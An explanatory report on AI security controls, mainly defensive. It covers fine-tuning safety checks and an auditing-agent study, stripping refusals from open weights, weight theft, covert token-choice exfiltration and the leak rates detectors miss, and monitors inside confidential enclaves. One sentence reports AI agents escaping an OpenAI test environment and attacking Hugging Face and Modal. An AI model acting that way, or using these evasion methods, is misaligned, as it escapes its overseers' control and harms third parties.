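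Azure checks training examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before fine-tuning starts, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which dates from the GPT-4o era. If it finds any of these above a set severity, the job fails, and customers can't change the limits. On Bedrock, automated tests can stop a job whose examples may break Anthropic's terms, according to AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues*.

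After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the altered model to look for the same four kinds of harm. It keeps only the verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a broader test with 13 categories, including instructions for illegal acts. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which one. Naming the category helps honest customers correct mistakes, but attackers also learn from it what to hide. Neither company's list has a separate category for biological weapons or hacking.

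OpenAI and Google serve fine-tuned models from their own systems, so they can withdraw them later. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* gives the customer an address for the tuned model in Google's cloud. Tinker is more permissive, because Thinking Machines may let customers download the weights of some open models they have tuned there, and suspending a customer's account has no effect on a downloaded copy. Thinking Machines' terms also give it the right, "but not the obligation", to monitor customers' data and use, so the terms don't establish how much monitoring it does.

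OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027, but their existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models. The service now tunes only versions of GPT-4.1, which are far behind OpenAI's best models. Microsoft, by contrast, extended training of GPT-4o for existing Azure customers.

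Withholding fine-tuning on the newest models is a stronger control than any filter, but customers who want to adapt a model may choose an open-weight one instead. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported growing demand for open-weight models from companies that want cheaper AI they can customise.

### How well the checks work

The best published measurements come from *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025), which used an AI model to audit fine-tuning jobs. The auditor could read the training examples, question the original and fine-tuned models, and run a standard test of 330 harmful prompts. It then scored the job's risk from 0 to 10.

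The auditor examined eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, 20 times each. The researchers had made all of them through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Neither the service's defences nor basic content moderation of the training data caught the harmful ones.

The table shows how many harmful models the auditor caught, depending on its tools and on how often the platform would accept a false alarm.

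| What the auditor could use | Caught with no false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training examples only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Examples, its own questions and the standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| The same, but with a test it could adapt to what it found | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

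The standard test resembles the checks that platforms run after training, and on its own it missed about four in five harmful models at the 1% level. Reading the training examples worked only slightly better. The auditor did best when it could use the examples to decide how to test the model. A platform can do this because it has both the examples and the model.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because a 1% false-alarm rate here means one false alarm in 100 audits (five harmless models, each audited 20 times). When the researchers allowed no false alarms instead of one, the detection rate of the auditor with all its tools fell from 56.2% to 6.2%. Some of the false alarms may also have been partly justified. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported in 2024 that training data that looks harmless can still weaken a model's safeguards.

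Suppose a platform receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a month, of which ten are malicious. At a 1% false positive rate, the auditor would flag five or six of the malicious jobs and about 100 honest ones. A small team could review that many, whereas monitoring conversations can produce 100,000 false alarms a day.

But an attacker can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, at least one of three attempts would go undetected about 82% of the time. The auditor is therefore much more useful if the platform can ban an attacker after the first alarm and recognise the same person when they return, which requires better vetting than checking an email address and a payment card.

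Two newer proposals also use the platform's access to the weights. *CANARY* (2026) presents a tool for finding amounts of harmful training data too small to detect by testing the model's answers, although its experiments used only invented medical advice. *SLDR* (2026) proposes that the platform repair the model after every job, using a stored set of harmful requests paired with safe answers. The platform then wouldn't have to decide whether the customer meant harm, but it would still have to withhold the weights, because a customer with a copy could fine-tune the model again.

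### The same job on rented machines

Now suppose somebody rents eight chips for ten hours to remove the refusals from an open-weight model. With the same chips and utilisation as in the earlier example of compute accounting, the job uses:

10^15 × 0.4 × 36,000 × 8 ≈ 1.2 × 10^20 operations

The large training run in that example, with 10,000 chips for 90 days, used about 270,000 times as much compute as this fine-tuning job. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is about 87,000 times the job's compute. Ansari cites research that lists fine-tuning a smaller existing model as one of four ways to get strong abilities while staying below a training threshold.

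An attacker may also need less than ten hours on eight chips. Stanford HAI described a fine-tuning job on OpenAI's service that overrode many of a model's safeguards for $0.20.

The infrastructure provider sees one server under heavy load for ten hours, perhaps after a large download from a model repository. The laboratory chatbot, running on eight chips rented around the clock, would use nearly 17 times as many chip-hours in a week as that job.

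If 10,000 customers ran small fine-tuning jobs in a month and ten were malicious, even a classifier that detected training perfectly from telemetry would flag all 10,000, and the provider would have no basis for choosing which ten to investigate. Inspecting customers' files, which goes beyond telemetry, might help.

The provider can still cut off the customer after a tip from the police or a victim. By then, the ten hours of fine-tuning may have ended long ago, and the customer may have stored the altered weights somewhere else.

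### Why the lead of closed models matters

The harm a fine-tuned model can do depends partly on how capable it was before fine-tuning. Restricting fine-tuning on closed platforms keeps a new ability away from determined attackers only until an open-weight model has it too.

Attackers can narrow the gap between open and closed models by using more compute per answer. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model that beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. They argue that controls on individual models largely depend on closed models staying ahead, because open-weight models are harder to control.

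Even a short lead can help defenders. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could prepare their defences. Thinking Machines cites this as a template for staged release, in which access widens from monitored use to hosted fine-tuning and perhaps eventually to open weights. Software companies can fix many flaws in a few months, but that is very little time to prepare for a new biological threat.

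Before Thinking Machines released the weights of its own model, Inkling, it assumed that somebody would remove the model's refusals. It therefore fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and tested them on tasks involving cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. These versions were no more capable at these tasks than existing open-weight models, so the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add much risk.

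This is a better test than checking whether the original model refuses, but it becomes easier to pass with each release. If every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those already available, small increases in danger could add up to a large one. Thinking Machines acknowledges that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

### Public model repositories

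Customers can fine-tune Inkling on Tinker or download it from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. If Thinking Machines suspends a customer from Tinker, the customer can download the same model and continue fine-tuning it on rented machines. Hugging Face could remove the model, but copies already downloaded would remain.

A repository can examine files more closely than an infrastructure provider can, because people upload the weights for others to use. Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code and leaked passwords. These scans protect people who download a model, but they don't reveal whether the model will help somebody make a weapon.

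To find that out, the repository would have to run the model and test its answers, which would be expensive for a site with more than a million models. It also wouldn't usually have the training examples, which helped Egler and colleagues' auditor decide what to test. It would have to rely mainly on the kind of standard tests that detected 19.4% of harmful models in their experiment.

Many altered models are much easier to find because the people who upload them advertise them as "uncensored". *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) studied 8,608 listings of models with altered safeguards. In tests on a sample, the altered models complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19% for unaltered models. Their wide availability suggests that repositories tolerate many such models. Some have legitimate uses, such as safety research or fiction that ordinary models refuse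 to write.

The developer's licence may be stricter than the repository's rules. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to Inkling's downloaded weights and any modified version. It forbids removing safeguards for prohibited purposes, such as making biological weapons. The company can cite the policy to complain about a public copy, but it cannot see what people do with a private one and has to rely partly on reports by email.

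Removing a model from a hosting site can make it harder for casual users to find, but it does little to stop someone determined to get a copy, as the known removals show. In 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that its creator had fine-tuned on posts from an abusive message board. People who had already downloaded it kept their copies. In 2025, the image-model repository Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media then reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

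### The EU's one-third guideline

A government could instead make the person who alters a model responsible for it. The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document it and have a copyright policy, among other duties. The developer of a model with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, somebody who modifies another company's model takes on these duties, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than one third of the computing that went into training the original. The duties cover only the modification. For example, the modifier would document the new training data, but not the data the original developer used.

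If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the limit would be about 10^25 operations. The ten-hour job uses about 1/90,000 of that, and the same eight chips would need about 99 years to reach the limit.

The modifier often won't know how much computing the original model took. If they can't estimate it, the guidelines instead use one third of the relevant threshold in the act, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. The job is still nearly 300 times below the lower figure.

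The rule sensibly spares the many businesses that make small changes to a model from a developer's paperwork. But it is a poor way to find dangerous fine-tuning, because removing refusals takes so little computing. A limit low enough to cover our ten-hour job would also cover the hospital with its letters, and a criminal would be unlikely to file the documents. Ansari cites Williams and colleagues, who favour voluntary guidance and duties on the original developer before direct regulation of those who adapt models.

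### Controls built into the weights

Before releasing a model's weights, the original developer can, for example, leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the model's refusals doesn't expose much dangerous knowledge.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of such text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by earlier methods applied after training, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

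That is a strong result, but the attack was small compared with what an attacker could afford. Training usually takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the attack used:

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

That is about a tenth of the ten-hour job on eight chips. An attacker would also need to get the missing text, which may be harder than renting the machines.

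The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the request, so an attacker could connect the model to a search tool instead of retraining it. Thinking Machines adds that a capable model may be able to work out some of the missing knowledge itself. It considers filtering promising in biology, where much of the knowledge comes from specific experiments and protocols. Filtering seems less suited to preventing hacking, because ordinary programmers need many of the same skills.

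Another option is to make the weights resist harmful fine-tuning. According to *A Few Steps Further* (2026), an attacker needs a model that complies with harmful requests and remains generally capable. The paper measures each property with a loss, which is lower when the model predicts the right text more accurately. The attacker wants a low loss on harmful answers without raising the loss on ordinary tasks. A defence can work by keeping the loss on harmful answers high, or by making the model useless for ordinary tasks once that loss falls.

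These defences are hard to sustain because the attacker chooses the data, the training method and how long to train. They "erode under continued training", as the paper's title puts it. A defence that holds for 100 updates may fail before 10,000, and the extra updates may take only a few more hours on rented machines.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes protecting a small, safety-critical part of the weights, for example by encrypting it, and leaving the rest open. The experiments assume an attacker with a single chip and about 100 harmful examples. They exclude attackers who remove, replace or separately retrain the protected part, on the grounds that this is much more expensive than ordinary fine-tuning. This defence could deter people with little money or skill, but it offers less assurance against an attacker who can rent eight chips and has time to experiment.

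## Protecting model weights from theft

Platform controls on fine-tuning protect a closed model only while nobody outside has a copy of its weights. A large model can have a trillion weights, which take up about a terabyte at one byte each. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but AI chips normally compute with unencrypted numbers, so a company that runs a model has to decrypt its weights somewhere.

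### Where the weights are readable

During training, the developer's software regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. The finished weights then go into cloud storage. When a platform starts the model, a server fetches the file, decrypts it in its own memory and copies the weights to the memory of its AI chips, where they stay for as long as the model runs. A large service repeats this on many servers.

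| Place | Who controls access | Who could steal or leak the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The developer or platform that owns the account; the infrastructure provider runs the disks | Anyone with a login that opens the files; the provider's staff, if they can also get the decryption key |
| Server memory | Whoever runs the operating system; on virtual machines, also the provider through its hypervisor | An intruder in the serving software; a provider employee with control of the hypervisor |
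| Chip memory | Whoever runs the software on the chips; the provider controls physical access | An intruder in the serving software; somebody in the building with specialised equipment |
| Backups and old checkpoints | Whoever made the copies | Anyone who finds a copy with weaker protection than the original |
| Staff machines | The employer | The employee, a thief or malware |

Confidential computing, where it is available, can hide the contents of memory from the machine's owner, but it does not protect a copy of the weights on a laptop. According to *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, though the speaker expected companies to increasingly confine weights to data centres.

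### Who applies which control

The infrastructure provider guards the data center, keeps customers' workloads separate and maintains the firmware, the built-in software that starts a server and its chips. Customers can do little about any of these. Someone who alters the firmware may control the server before the customer's operating system has loaded.

The model developer decides which of its own staff and programs can reach the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the rules the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, so a thief would need more than one employee's password. The permission soon expires. Staff computers run only approved programs, and some changes to sensitive code need additional reviews.

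A model-serving platform that runs another company's model holds a copy of it. According to AWS's documentation, Bedrock keeps these copies in deployment accounts operated by the Bedrock team, with a separate account for each developer in each region. After a developer delivers its model and AWS copies it into the account, the developer can't access the account. Customers can't access it either, but they can send requests to the model.

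This separation limits the damage from a break-in elsewhere, because someone who steals an Anthropic employee's login can't use it to open the copy of the weights at AWS. But it also means Anthropic has to rely on AWS to notice if an AWS employee copies them.

Every additional company that hosts a model gives thieves another copy of the weights to target. Anthropic tries to manage this risk by requiring outside hosts to have security controls equivalent to its own. These include audit logs, protection against insiders, code review by more than one person, and approval before anyone deploys a model.

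### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND, proposed a scale for how well a company protects its weights. A summary published under the same title by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack, by attackers who range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. The table follows the definitions in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

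| Level | What the system can probably withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies and similar institutions |
| SL5 | Most of those institutions' top-priority operations |

Outsiders have to estimate where most companies stand. The speaker in *Security* offered a personal estimate because the companies' levels weren't public.

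Anthropic's 2025 report uses the company's own scale, but it lists the attackers that its "ASL-3" measures should stop, including organised criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and "basic insiders". The list leaves out sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state and state hackers who target the company specifically. The measures are therefore close to SL3, but weaker against insiders.

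The gap matters more when another company hosts the model. A few senior engineers at a cloud company might be able to bypass its internal controls, and several of the largest cloud companies develop competing models.

SL5 is still at the design stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from March, is meant to enable leading developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The standard is intended to protect against an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

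One design puts the weights in "weight enclaves", each in a single building with no internet connection. Only approved and signed code can run there, nobody may bring in a wireless device, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks.

Much of this has to be in place years ahead, because a company can't quickly rebuild a data centre or redesign its chips. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. The security chiefs of OpenAI and the cloud company Fluidstack contributed to their work, as did Anthropic's deputy security chief, but this doesn't commit their employers to building any of these measures.

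The techniques that developers use to improve their models are also worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a similar five-level scale for them. An employee can give some of these techniques away in a short conversation, whereas stealing the weights requires moving a huge file.

### What a limit on outgoing traffic can do

Egress limits restrict how fast data can leave the place where the weights are. Because the weights are so large, stealing them then takes long enough for somebody to notice. Anthropic introduced "preliminary" limits in 2025 and described them as more experimental than its other measures. It hoped eventually to lower them enough that a thief who had broken into its systems would still struggle to get the weights out undetected. Setting the limits had already forced the company to learn what data was leaving its systems and why.

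The time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so at 10 gigabits a second:

8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

At 10 megabits a second:

8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^7 = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days

A security team can do a lot in nine days, but 13 minutes may pass before anyone reads the first alert.

The limit has to cover the whole service. If 10,000 servers could each send 10 megabits a second, a thief who controlled all of them could move the terabyte in 80 seconds. The limit also has to cover transfers within the same cloud, because a thief could copy the weights to another account there without using the internet.

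An intruder who controls a server can switch off a limit in its software, but not one in separate network equipment. On rented machines, the infrastructure provider owns that equipment and could enforce the limit without reading the traffic. This makes the limit one of the few protections for weights that suit the bottom of the stack.

A popular service, however, has to send out a lot of text. A computer can represent a token in about 16 bits, so a service that produces a million tokens a second needs at least 16 megabits a second, and the operator can't set a lower limit without slowing the service. A thief who took over all of that traffic could move the terabyte in 500,000 seconds, or about six days.

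Real services need more bandwidth than this. Cankaya and colleagues note that a service that streams its answers adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token. At a million tokens a second, this uses about 1.6 gigabits a second, enough to copy the weights out in under an hour and a half. The operator can avoid this by placing the bandwidth limit between the servers that run the model and those that add the packaging, so that only the tokens cross it.

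Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the traffic further, for example by removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. They acknowledge that their limit works only if the weights are much larger than the necessary output. The limit suits their main case, a developer using a powerful model for its own research, better than a chatbot with millions of users.

A limit on outgoing data can delay the theft of model weights, but for a busy public service the delay may be less than a week. To delay it longer, someone has to check that the outgoing text came from the model.

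### Checking that the output is genuine

A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server then picks one using random numbers. When "large" and "big" are almost equally likely, a thief who controls the server can pick "large" to send a 1 and "big" to send a 0, while an accomplice posing as a customer collects the answers. The text looks normal, so a filter for strange output would probably miss it.

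Rinberg and colleagues propose a check that relies on the server calculating its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. The same model, prompt and seed should produce the same tokens, so if the seed leads to "big", an answer containing "large" is suspicious.

The service records the prompt, seed and answer for every request. A trusted server then reruns a random sample of these requests and compares the tokens. This takes less compute than generating the answers again, because the server can check all the tokens in an answer at once.

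The two versions can differ even when nobody has interfered, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group their calculations. This can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. The check therefore estimates how likely each token was under normal operation and flags the implausible ones. A thief can still hide data in the differences that aren't flagged, but much less of it.

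On a model with 30 billion weights, the check reduced the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5%, with at most 1% false positives. This slows theft by a factor of more than 200. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day takes more than 200 days instead of one. For our million-token service, the same slowdown would extend the theft from six days to more than three years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

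The result depends on several assumptions. The trusted server and its records must be secure, and the thief must not know which answers the server will check. The server also needs its own copy of the weights, which must be protected too. The thief must have no other way to send data out, such as varying the timing of the answers. Cankaya and colleagues' proposed device for monitoring data centres would help prevent this, because it changes the timing of outgoing data and overwrites parts of the network labels where a thief could hide a message.

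The records also conflict with zero data retention, because a platform would have to keep each prompt and answer at least until the trusted server had decided whether to check them. The check does not stop distillation either, because distillation relies on genuine answers.

Rinberg and colleagues left open how many suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried raising one at the first token that the 2025 method classed as dangerous. Across four models, this missed every simulated leak by a thief who didn't know the seeds and raised an alarm on every stream of honest traffic. The thief had used only likely tokens, which the method classed as suspicious rather than dangerous.

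Honest mismatches were common, appearing in between 41% and 87% of answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore look for mismatches where the choice between tokens wasn't close, and combine the evidence from many answers. After each answer, they multiply a running score by:

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise. The rate q is a cautious estimate of how often this happens in honest traffic, and λ controls how much each answer changes the score. If q is 10% and λ is at its maximum of 5, an answer with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. In honest traffic, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow.

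The full test averages seven such scores, each for a different size of mismatch, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long the monitoring continues. The guarantee holds only while the prompts and software resemble those used to estimate q, so the operator may have to recalibrate the test after an update.

The new test caught every leak by a thief who didn't know the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knows the seeds can limit changes to tokens where the choice was nearly tied, and is much harder to catch. The test always caught this thief on one model at a leak rate of 0.026 bits per token, but never did on another within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

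At 0.030 bits per token, our million-token service would take more than eight years to leak a terabyte, but it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about 8,400 tokens, or a few long answers. The check therefore protects the weights much better than it protects the keys to the storage that holds them.

Only a company with both the weights and the seeds can run the check. The developer can run it on its own interface. On Bedrock, AWS would have to run it, because the developer can't enter the deployment account. An infrastructure provider that rents out machines can't run it because it has neither.

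### When the customer brings the weights

If the laboratory firm trains its own model on years of private experiments and runs it on rented machines, it becomes both the model developer and the model-serving platform. It therefore has to apply most of the controls itself.

| Control | Who can apply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, firmware and separation from other customers | The infrastructure provider | The firm has to trust the provider's audits and contract |
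| Updates to the operating system and serving software | The firm | A small firm may install them late |
| Staff logins and approval by two people | The firm | With five employees, the second person may always be available but rarely ask questions |
| Encryption of stored weights | The firm, often using the provider's tools | An intruder with the firm's login may be able to use the key |
| Limit on outgoing traffic | The firm in its software; the provider in its network | The provider doesn't know which large transfers are legitimate |
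| Checking outputs against the model | The firm | It needs a separate trusted server and staff who understand the alarms |

On bare metal the division is nearly the same, except that the provider separates its customers through the network alone.

The firm's model is also easier to move than a leading developer's. Its eight billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 16 gigabytes, which a thief could copy out in about three and a half hours at 10 megabits a second. If the chatbot produces only 1,000 tokens a second, the firm could in theory limit the model's output to 16 kilobits a second, so that the theft would take about 93 days. In practice, the firm also has to move updates, logs and backups, so it would need separate routes for these and a way to stop a thief from using those routes.

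The provider could offer a limit on transfers that only a second employee of the customer can lift. Without that limit, the provider has little reason to block a large transfer, because a customer moving its model to a cheaper cloud can produce the same traffic as a thief with the customer's login.

### Two breaches in 2026

In October 2026, criminals twice broke into Fireworks AI, a platform that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. The first time, they used Fireworks' internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. Fireworks later found that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The "secrets" include the keys that let one program log in to another. The platform failed to protect the unfinished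 models that customers had entrusted to it.

Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the second break-in started one layer down, at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The day after getting into the provider, the attackers used that access to reach those machines and ran a program that exposed more customer data. The provider had failed to keep the attackers out, but Fireworks had also left a route from its development machines to its customers' data.

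The criminals aimed to steal and resell access to models, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). They may not have been particularly interested in the unfinished weights, but someone who was could have used the same route. Fireworks replaced credentials, restricted its internal network and temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading their own datasets. It found no evidence that prompts or answers from its model-serving service had leaked.

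The stolen credentials also gave access to systems outside Fireworks, including those of two customers described in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026). An attacker used Fireworks' valid login to read drivers' licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, without setting off Uber's alerts. The coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to stored records of its coding agents' work. Those records contained further passwords and keys, which led to a tampered programming extension appearing in Cursor's marketplace.

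Fortune (2026) confirmed that AI agents that had broken out of an OpenAI test environment attacked Hugging Face, the model repository, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing for AI. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, but it found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models. For a repository of open weights, tampering is a greater danger than theft because many people will download and run the altered copy.

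Modal's chief technology officer told Fortune that the agents got in through a flaw in a customer's code running on Modal's machines, and that Modal's own systems had no flaw. If so, the customer, not Modal, failed to secure its part of the stack. Tenant isolation keeps an intruder in one customer's account from reaching other customers, but any weights that this customer kept within reach of the faulty code would have been exposed.

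## Confidential computing: protection from the host, and the loss of the host's view

A developer that puts its model weights on another company's machines normally has to trust that company's staff not to copy them. Confidential computing reduces this need for trust by using hardware to block the machine's owner from accessing part of the machine. But the owner then can't see what a customer is doing there, which can make misuse harder to detect.

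### How the hardware keeps the host out

Engineers call the protected part of a machine a trusted execution environment, or an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to run an AI model inside one. In outline, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, no software can read this key.
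2. When the cloud starts an enclave, the processor encrypts or isolates its memory, so that neither the operating system nor the hypervisor can read it.
3. The hardware calculates a hash of the software it loads. This hash is the "measurement", and changing one line of the program changes it.
4. The hardware signs the measurement, which produces the attestation. The attestation also contains a public key that the enclave has just created. Anyone can use that key to encrypt a message that only this enclave can open.
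5. A key server holds the key to the encrypted weights. It checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one the developer approved. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key for this enclave and sends it.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside the enclave and starts the model.

The AI chip needs its own protection because it is separate from the server's main processor. In Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the key server receives evidence about both the chip and the processor. Large models need several AI chips, so the links between them have to be encrypted too. Nvidia's B200 and B300 servers encrypt these links for up to eight chips, and its newer Vera Rubin system puts 72 chips in one protected area.

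The protection is only as strong as the rules for releasing the decryption key. The easiest option is to use the cloud provider's own key service, but the provider could then, in principle, bypass the rules and decrypt the weights. A thief with the developer's administrator login could also decrypt the weights by editing the rules. The developer can instead run a key server elsewhere, but this is harder to build securely. For the top two levels of RAND's scale, the key has to be created inside the enclave and stay there.

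The key server must also stop accepting old versions of the program. A version with a known flaw still produces a genuine attestation, so an attacker could start it, let it obtain the key and then exploit the flaw.

In theory, a computer could avoid the problem by calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. This is far too slow for a chatbot. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for confidential model serving, cites a system that produces about 0.2 tokens a second this way. At that speed, a 300-token answer would take 25 minutes.

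### What the provider can still see

Confidential computing hides the contents of a customer's work but not its size.

| What the provider can learn or do | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Read weights, prompts and answers in memory | Technically possible through the hypervisor | No |
| Identify the program | Possible by inspecting the machine | Only from the attestation, if it recognises the hash |
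| Use debugging tools and performance counters | Possible in some setups | The hardware disables them inside the enclave |
| Measure power, timing and traffic volume | Yes | Yes |
| Count the chips and hours on the bill | Yes | Yes |
| Stop the machine | Yes | Yes |

A provider can therefore still estimate how much computing a customer has used. It may also be able to recognise a large training run, depending on the method it uses. Gargiulo and Kulp's external probe should still work, but the accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would depend on which chip readings the protected mode leaves available.

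Confidential computing prevents the provider from investigating a report of misuse by reading the machine's memory. If the police report that a customer is running a model to attack hospitals, the provider of an ordinary virtual machine may be able to copy the machine's memory and look for evidence. On a confidential machine, the copy would be encrypted. The provider could still shut the customer down, but would have to do so based on the tip alone.

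Bare-metal providers would lose less visibility because they don't run a hypervisor. A model-serving platform would lose the most because its monitoring depends on reading text. Nvidia advertises that "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at users' conversations. That is good for a patient's privacy, but it would also shut out the reviewers who investigate attacks, because the hardware blocks employees regardless of their reason for looking.

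### Putting the monitor inside the enclave

One way around this is to put the monitoring software inside the enclave with the model. The attestation would then cover both, so an outsider could confirm, without seeing any conversations, that the monitor was part of the program. This would extend Heim and colleagues' idea of letting customers prove facts about their work.

A hospital might want to use a closed model to summarise letters about patients. The developer wouldn't want the hospital or the cloud provider to copy the model's weights, and the hospital wouldn't want the developer or the cloud provider to read the letters. The cloud provider would want some assurance that nobody is using its machines to plan an attack.

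The developer writes a program that loads the model, answers requests and scores each one with a misuse classifier. When a score is too high, the program sends the full text to the hospital's security staff and only the category and severity to the cloud. All three organisations read the source code, build the program from it and check that they get the same hash. Without this check, whoever built the program could add a hidden function.

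The developer encrypts the weights, stores them in the cloud and sets its key server to release the key only to a program with the approved hash. The cloud starts the program, which gets the key and loads the model. Before sending a letter, the hospital's software checks the attestation and encrypts the letter with the enclave's public key. The cloud handles only encrypted letters and encrypted summaries.

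Suppose someone at the hospital asks how to grow a dangerous virus. The cloud provider receives an alert about a severe biological risk from the hospital's account, but doesn't see the question. The provider can ask the hospital to investigate, or it can suspend the service. If the hospital or the provider tried to run a version without the classifier, the hash would change and the key server wouldn't release the key. If the developer added code to copy the letters, the hospital's software would detect the wrong hash and send nothing.

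Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe nearly all of these parts, but not the misuse classifier. Commercial designs may also leave monitoring to the customer. In Nvidia's reference design for confidential virtual machines, the data owner controls which measurements leave the system. That suits a customer worried about privacy, such as a hospital, but not a cloud provider that suspects its customer of misuse.

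Even with the classifier in place, the attestation shows only which program started, not how well it works. The signature is just as valid if the classifier misses most attacks. An attacker could also exploit a bug in how the program reads requests to take control of the enclave after the hardware has measured it.

False alarms are also harder to handle, because only the hospital's staff can read the flagged text. If they dismiss a real alert, the cloud provider and the developer have no direct way to find out.

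Another difficulty is that publishing the classifier would help attackers practise against it. The developer could encrypt the classifier's weights and include only their hash in the measurement, but then the hospital couldn't be sure what the classifier reports. A classifier that reports questions about viruses could also report questions about abortion or politics. An independent auditor could inspect it, but the hospital would have to trust the auditor.

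To detect an attack spread over several conversations, the enclave would also need to store earlier requests. It could encrypt them so that only the approved program can read them. This would prevent the cloud's staff from reading them, but it would not satisfy a customer that wants nobody to store its text.

The arrangement works in this example because the hospital needs the developer's key to the weights. An open-weight model has no such key, so the firm with the laboratory chatbot could download one and run it in its own enclave without the monitor. The infrastructure provider could refuse to host any enclave without an approved monitor, but the firm could rent an ordinary machine or go to another provider. A requirement that applied only to confidential machines would mostly burden customers who had chosen them for privacy.

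Ansari rated attested model serving "near-term", meaning that companies could probably offer it within two or three years. Across twelve combinations of adversary and ability, Ansari judged it adequate in two, partly effective in six, inadequate in one and not applicable in three. A stronger version would give every answer its own hardware-backed certificate, but Ansari put this five to ten years away.

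Another proposal would add a separate "guarantee processor" to the AI chip, in a tamper-proof case, to watch every instruction and data transfer. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip. A single processor is easier to protect than thousands of small monitoring circuits, but an attacker who compromises it defeats the whole system.

### What companies sell in late 2026

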